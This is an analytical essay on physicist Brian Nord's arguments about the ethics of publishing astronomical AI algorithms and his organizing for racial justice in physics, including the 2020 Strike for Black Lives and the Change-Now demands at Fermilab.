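Nord had first made the case to his profession in a submission to Astro2020, the survey in which US astronomers set their priorities for the decade. In *Algorithms and Statistical Models for Scientific Discovery in the Petabyte Era*, Nord, Connolly and colleagues (2019) made six recommendations, most of them about funding, training and collaboration. The last is that astronomers should hold community-wide discussions about the social uses of the algorithms they contribute to, and draw up a strategic plan for their role. In a short section on ethics, Nord and his colleagues cite fake videos, automation of jobs, criminal justice and surveillance. They also note that space scientists and physicists helped create satellite navigation and nuclear technology, and urge astronomers to do more to reckon with such effects.

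The recommendation just before it is that astronomers and funding agencies should "encourage, support, and require" the open publication of algorithms. Nord and his 37 co-authors, two of them at Google, gave each recommendation a time frame, with open publication as short-term and the discussion of ethics as long-term. On that timetable, the code would be public well before astronomers had agreed on what to do about its uses.

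They did not discuss this conflict, though it follows from their reasoning. They wanted open publication partly because it speeds up the adoption of new methods, and they warn in their section on ethics that useful advances are likely to be adopted readily elsewhere.

Much of what troubled Nord about the sentencing program was its secrecy, which courts could remedy by disclosing the programs they use so that defendants and journalists can check them. Publishing a better astronomical method is a different kind of openness, because it gives everyone a tool, including companies that keep their own products secret. The ProPublica case is therefore a good argument for making courts disclose, but it has little bearing on what astronomers should publish. The better argument for publishing is that other researchers cannot reproduce or correct a result without the code.

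Nord told the Harvard audience that he and a few colleagues had investigated whether he could prevent people from using a tool. He had expected the answer to be no, and he still did not believe he could stop them. If he is right, a discussion of the risks is most useful before publication, when the scientist can still decide what to release. As one way to prompt this discussion, Thais described a requirement planned for 2020 by NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, that every submission include a statement on its ethical aspects and social consequences. Astronomers could require the same statement whenever they require code. This would make researchers think about misuse, but it would not prevent misuse.

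### Does astronomy's contribution matter?

At Harvard, Evan Bauer asked Nord whether astronomers should be so concerned about classifying galaxies. Bauer said that even if every astronomer and particle physicist worked on AI full time and released everything, it would be "a drop in the bucket" compared with companies like Google or Facebook, which had far more resources and were working on more dangerous things.

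Nord agreed, and said the remaining question was what responsibility he and his community had. He compared this with the early atomic age and asked what scientists had owed the world if they felt they had to develop the technology. He added that a seemingly small contribution could have a larger effect, and that he didn't think there was a perfect answer.

The atomic comparison does not really answer Bauer's point. The Manhattan Project physicists built the bomb themselves and knew what it was for, whereas Bauer was saying that astronomers contribute very little to AI and are not working on its dangerous uses. Astronomers' work could have a larger effect, but that is true of almost any research.

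Nord and Thais have supplied parts of better replies to Bauer's objection. One is that people, as well as code, move from physics into other fields. Thais noted that many graduate students and postdocs leave physics to work on AI at technology companies. João Caldeira, who wrote the pendulum study with Nord, left for Google in 2020, although Nord said Caldeira went into software engineering and did not particularly want to do more machine learning. People who leave take what they have learned about misuse with them, so teaching it could matter even if astronomers' algorithms never do. Nord also told Symmetry that physicists can use their expertise to explain the technology to citizens and policymakers. That duty comes from understanding neural networks, however little a physicist has done to improve them. Bauer's objection does not rule out this duty, but the argument for it no longer depends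 on the claim that better galaxy recognition means better facial recognition.

Another astronomer, Lilianne Nakazono, doubted that there was much of a problem. *Panel Discussion* (Cabrera, Hong and colleagues, 2022) sets out the panellists' differing views on machine learning in astronomy, from a session that did not include Nord. In it, Nakazono wrote that the worst AI can do in astronomy is misclassify a galaxy as a star. She thought harassment by colleagues and supervisors was a much bigger ethical problem for the field. She is right about a galaxy classifier used only in astronomy, but Nord is concerned about methods that are also used outside it.

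Yuan-Sen Ting, a fellow panellist, unintentionally supported Nord's argument by recommending astronomical data to deep-learning researchers. He said the data raise almost no ethical concerns and could help researchers understand their methods mathematically. If so, astronomy does contribute to the general technology, and its data are attractive partly because they are harmless. Sungwook Hong agreed that students need to learn AI ethics, mainly because they may work outside astronomy, but preferred a university-wide course to one taught by astronomers.

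### Ethics in the plans for physics

Nord hoped to take the question to Snowmass, the exercise in which US particle physicists periodically plan their next decade of research. He told Gizmodo that he and others would write a white paper on why physicists, their institutions and their funders should care about the algorithms they were adopting so quickly. At Harvard he invited the audience to join in. The paper does not seem to have appeared. *Report of the Topical Group on Environmental and Societal Impacts* (Bloom, Boisvert and Headley, 2022) lists five submissions to the Snowmass group where Nord's paper would have fitted best. Three were about the environment, one about laboratories and their local communities, and one about nuclear non-proliferation.

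The technical side of Nord's programme gained more support. Snowmass had its first group dedicated to AI, and in the group's report, *Snowmass 2021 Computational Frontier CompF03 Topical Group Report* (2022), Shanahan, Terao and Whiteson called it vital that physicists can validate a model's decisions and quantify the uncertainty in them. *Exploring the Quantum Universe* (2024), the national plan that followed Snowmass, has a section on ethical research whose two principles are telling the truth and treating others with respect. Both principles concern how physicists conduct their research, not what others do with their software.

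More recent plans for AI in physics mention the subject but do not cover it. *Strategic White Paper on AI Infrastructure for Particle, Nuclear, and Astroparticle Physics* (Caron, Ipp and colleagues, 2025) makes 12 recommendations for Europe. A footnote says that it does not cover AI ethics and governance, and refers readers to other work, including two papers by Thais. In February 2026 several hundred physicists published a plan for the United States, *Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics* (Aarrestad, Abdelhamid and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a national effort equivalent to at least 120 full-time staff for five years. One of its four main goals is autonomous experiments, which are closely related to Nord's self-driving telescopes. The plan places "responsible use of emerging AI technologies" beyond its technical scope and leaves it to future community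 efforts.

Individual physicists have continued to raise the question. In *What is AI, what is it not, how we use it* (2025), David urges colleagues to examine the harm AI systems do in society as well as their uses in physics. Kazuhiro Terao, who contributed text to the 2026 plan, invited Thais to speak on ethics at a 2023 summer school at the SLAC laboratory.

The 2026 plan does not list Nord as an author. His comments to Symmetry in May 2024 were about image recognition and error estimates, so they do not show what he thinks of the language models and AI agents that the plan relies on.

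## Organizing for racial justice in physics

When Nord joined the Dark Energy Survey in 2012, he was, as far as he knew, the only Black American man among more than 400 scientists. According to the University of Chicago, that was still true in June 2020, when he wrote an open letter to his colleagues. The letter appeared on *Wednesday, June 10*, the Particles for Justice web page for a one-day academic strike he had helped start. He recalled that the management committee rebuffed his request for a survey of the working climate. In 2017 he became co-chair of a diversity committee, and within months the other co-chair stopped responding to him. He also objected to colleagues who defended diversity as a source of innovation or productivity, asking, "Why isn't our humanity enough?"

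### The Strike for Black Lives

Particles for Justice is a group of physicists that formed in 2018, after a theorist giving a talk at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, suggested that women were less capable in his field. Nord and Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, began discussing a protest with the group on June 1, 2020, a week after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. In *What I wanted when I called for a Strike for Black Lives*, Prescod-Weinstein (2020) traced the protest's form to her family, which had organized union strikes and an annual women's strike. She wrote that people work hard on strike days but refuse to carry on with business as usual.

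Brittany Kamai, who had worked with Nord at Fermilab as a graduate student, was planning a similar protest under the name #ShutDownSTEM. Colorlines' *Scientists Around the World Took a Day Off to Protest Systemic Racism* lists Nord among the people she was messaging about it on June 1. The two efforts kept their own names but both chose June 10.

Reporters tended to treat Nord as the leader. Particles for Justice objected that reporters repeatedly contacted him but not Prescod-Weinstein, and called this misogynoir, meaning prejudice against Black women. The group said that the two had developed the idea together, in coordination with Kamai and others, and that it had no single leader.

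The organizers asked Black academics to rest and everyone else to stop research, teaching and meetings for the day and take action against racism. They did not want more diversity seminars or training in implicit bias. AIP's *Scientists to Strike for Black Lives, #ShutDownSTEM on June 10* (2020) lists some of their suggestions, such as planning how to respond to police brutality, pressing for changes in campus security and donating a day's pay. The #ShutDownSTEM organizers focused more on changing the work itself, including how academics write recommendation letters, whom they cite and how they choose students. Neither group wanted to interrupt urgent research on COVID-19, and people who feared for their jobs did not have to take part.

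The call went online on June 5 with about 120 pledges. Scientific American's *Scientists and Others Stage a #Strike4BlackLives* reported more than 4,600, and the organizers' website gives a final count of 5,874 at noon on the day of the strike. The pledges don't show what people did with their time. The website now opens with a later statement, *Attacks on Black and LGBTQ+ Visibility Are Authoritarian* (2023), which Nord did not sign.

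In response, the Dark Energy Survey, the Rubin Observatory's survey and LIGO, which detects gravitational waves, cancelled meetings. The journals *Science* and *Nature* paused publishing, as did arXiv, the server where physicists post new papers. Axios' *Scientists pause their work in order to highlight racism in academia* (2020) lists the American Astronomical Society and the American Geophysical Union among the participants. At Harvard, the science division and the engineering school closed their laboratories, according to the Harvard Gazette's *STEM takes a knee for reflection and reckoning* (2020).

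It was easy for these institutions to stop for a day, as Prescod-Weinstein had expected. She wrote that she would consider it a small victory if even 5% of those who took up the work continued it. Sam McDermott, another organizer, proposed a much stricter test to the University of Chicago: whether institutions reflect the country's makeup at every level, from students to directors.

### Change-Now

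The argument at Fermilab began on June 2, 2020, when the laboratory emailed its staff. It asked those who joined the protests to do so peacefully, and told them to reject racism and respect "all thoughtful and constructive views". It admitted that progress on diversity had been "glacial" and warned that this would put it at a competitive disadvantage.

Five Black physicists there, Doug Berry, Jessica Esquivel, Nord, Bryan Ramson and Tammy Walton, wrote demands under the name Change-Now. They called the email racist because it dwelt on violence by protesters but omitted police violence, never said that Black lives matter, and presented competitiveness as the reason to value Black staff. Esquivel told the American Physical Society (APS) that colleagues were going through their days "like nothing was happening". She said the laboratory had only five Black scientists at the time.

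Change-Now put the Black share of the scientific staff at under 5%, compared with 15% of the US population. Its authors wanted 15% within three years, starting with five postdocs, ten scientists, two senior managers and one member of the directorate by early 2021. They also wanted the laboratory to:

- pay scientists for work on outreach and diversity, including back pay for Black scientists who had done it cheaply or for free
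- adopt a code of conduct with penalties, and withdraw research resources after documented racist behaviour
- publish everyone's salary and the results of a 2019 staff survey
- let outside organizations monitor its progress
- fund education and hiring programmes in Black communities through a new non-profit run by Black people

One of Change-Now's demands takes up Nord's argument about galaxies and faces. It calls for an office to assess and approve research on ethical grounds, and gives possible contributions to facial recognition as an example. The office would have clearer authority than the agencies Nord described to Gizmodo, since he left open whether they could block a project. This demand is in tension with the paper's demand for academic freedom, because a scientist whose work the office refused to approve would probably feel less free.

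The document called for a response by July 6 and a plan by August 6. According to Change-Now, the directorate replied on July 6 with a memo supporting the document's seven main principles. By August 6, the directorate had asked several groups for ideas and created the post of chief equity, diversity and inclusion officer, but there was still no full plan.

The National Association of Scholars' *Fermilab Concedes to Woke Physicists* says the laboratory promptly promoted three members of Change-Now, Nord received tenure, and the director, Nigel Lockyer, chose him to lead a renewed push for diversity. The article is hostile to the group and counts four Black members instead of five, so these claims need better confirmation. Fermilab later made two changes that match smaller demands. Its *Fiscal Year 2022*, a list of diversity news, records new codes for charging working time to diversity efforts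 and, in June 2022, Juneteenth as a paid holiday. Congress had made Juneteenth a federal holiday a year earlier, so the laboratory may have adopted it without the group's demand.

Critics thought the hiring target was impossible. The Washington Examiner's *Fermilab concedes to woke ignorance* said that Black people earn about nine physics doctorates a year, 1% of the total, while Change-Now's first round alone asked for 15 postdocs and scientists. The comparison is not quite fair, because a laboratory can also promote its own staff or hire people who graduated years ago. But if Fermilab reached 15% by recruiting from other physics institutions, those institutions would have fewer Black physicists and the field would have no more than before. Nausheen Shah, one of the strike's organizers, told Scientific American that universities use the shortage of candidates as an excuse. She wanted them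 to give more support to the Black students they already admit.

### Space Explorers and Black Light

Nord was already working with younger students through Space Explorers, which he was leading in 2020. The programme began in 1991 and brings 20 to 30 Chicago public high school students a year to the University of Chicago for weekly laboratory sessions and residential science institutes. According to the Kavli Institute for Cosmological Physics, it involves more than 100 hours a year, and students stay for two or three years on average. In the University of Chicago Magazine, Nord described mystery games in which students form and test hypotheses, and engineering projects in which they improve a design step by step.

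The Kavli Institute for Cosmological Physics says that graduates of its Space Explorers Program start college as science majors at a rate 500% higher than national and Chicago statistics would predict. That probably overstates the programme's effect. According to its 2026 flyer, *Space Explorers Program*, the institute seeks motivated students who have already shown an interest in science and technology, and many of them would have chosen science anyway. A fairer comparison would be with similar students who applied and did not get in.

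Nord wrote in the magazine that his mission "isn't to make scientists" but to help people see science as a tool that belongs to them, so the number of science majors is also a poor measure of his success. He thought teachers oversold science careers and neglected art, language and literature.

Black Light was for adults as well as students. Nord curated it with the astronomers Renée Hložek and Lucianne Walkowicz and the science writer Lauren Biron. According to the University of Toronto, the project started with a Black History Month and sent subscribers daily readings, videos and podcasts, with a new theme each week. Hložek said that white colleagues who wanted to help often didn't know where to begin. She hoped they would read the material and then start conversations in their own communities.

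The strike's organizers were wary of stopping there. "We wanted action, not another book club," Prescod-Weinstein wrote, though she also thought reading was important. Nord told the University of Toronto that he hoped Black Light would be only the start of people's learning.

### Justice, inclusion and objectivity

In January 2021 Nord told Astrobites that "equity, diversity, and inclusion" efforts "are not equivalent to justice" and often draw attention away from it, intentionally or not. Change-Now argued that justice requires an institution to answer for how it treats people and to remove the structures that harm them, while inclusion efforts usually require neither.

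In his open letter, Nord wrote that senior white colleagues could shout at women in meetings and still win promotion. A department could run a bias seminar every year without changing that. Under Change-Now's proposals, people who behaved this way could not hold leadership posts until they had learned to behave better.

The distinction is less sharp in practice. Change-Now also demanded training for all staff, wanted a more powerful diversity office, and counted the new chief officer as progress. Its plan differs from an ordinary diversity programme mainly in its deadlines, penalties and outside monitors.

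Nord told Astrobites that science aims to learn about nature "in an objective and unbiased way", but that scientists are not objective themselves and look foolish when they claim to be. In the magazine he wrote that biases enter the design of research, which then perpetuates them while appearing objective. The admissions network trained on past faculty decisions is an example.

Physicists already accept part of this, which is why they use controls and check one another's results. *Resistance to Critiques in the Academic Literature* (Reichhardt, Small and colleagues, 2023) objects to a much stronger position. Reichhardt, Small and colleagues criticized a study that claimed to find "whiteness" in introductory physics by analysing a six-minute video, arguing that it had no controls that could show its interpretation to be wrong. The researchers who did the study replied that the usual standards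 of science did not apply to it. Nord's comments to Astrobites don't commit him to that view. If scientists are biased, people who study racism in physics can be too, and both need controls.

Change-Now was less careful, saying that the pervasiveness of white supremacy "is a fact that is not open for debate" and comparing it to gravity. The National Association of Scholars quoted this as evidence of radical intolerance. The comparison is odd for physicists to make, because cosmologists test the theory of gravity, partly to see whether a different theory could explain the universe's accelerating expansion without dark energy. Fermilab's staffing figures were good evidence that few Black scientists worked there, but people could accept the figures and still disagree about the causes.

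### Inclusion plans and their end

By 2024 the Department of Energy required grant applicants to submit a plan for "Promoting Inclusive and Equitable Research", or PIER, and NASA had a similar requirement. That year the biomedical engineer Igor Efimov and seven co-authors argued that such rules politicized science funding. In their view, funding agencies were diverting money into activities "unrelated to the production of knowledge" and making applicants profess a belief in systemic barriers. They asked why a team that already treated everyone fairly should have to write a plan. *Comment on "Politicizing science funding undermines public trust in science"* (Herbert, 2025) quotes them at length to rebut them.

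John Herbert, a chemist at Ohio State University, replied that the plans didn't need any money attached. The Department of Energy ranked them well below scientific merit, and NASA said it would not use them to rank proposals. He also argued that such barriers are real, since 13% of US undergraduates are Black but fewer than 2% of chemistry and biology faculty are. He added that a workforce unlike the population will study different questions and may miss important ones.

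Herbert has the stronger argument about money but is less convincing about belief. He says that nobody has a constitutional right to research funding, but this does not settle whether the government may ask people to profess a belief in return for it. His defence also makes the plans look weak. If they cost nothing and hardly affected which proposals won, they resemble the inclusion efforts without accountability that Change-Now had criticized. The department justified the plans by saying that diverse views advance discovery. Nord had rejected that kind of reason in his letter, where he asked why humanity was not enough.

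The Trump administration took office in January 2025 and had ended both agencies' requirements by May, when Herbert published his comment. Scientists at Fermilab and the other national laboratories therefore no longer have to include such a plan when they apply to the department for research money. The requirement covered applications, so its end does not show what happened to the laboratories' own diversity offices or to the post Fermilab created in 2020.

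In its *Anniversary Statement (June 2021)*, Particles for Justice hoped that people would continue the work without needing a reminder. It issued its statement on Florida's education proposals in February 2023. In the last dated update to its demands, from August 2020, Change-Now said management had agreed that all seven items needed fundamental attention. It is unclear whether Black Light still sends out material.

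Space Explorers has continued under a new director, the physicist Abigail Vieregg, and took applications until February 22, 2026. UChicago News reported in October 2025, in *Chicago youth explore science on-campus with Space Explorers*, that an institute for AI in astronomy had given the program money to add AI to its curriculum. Vieregg planned to hire a graduate instructor to teach the students how to use AI tools and how the code behind them works.
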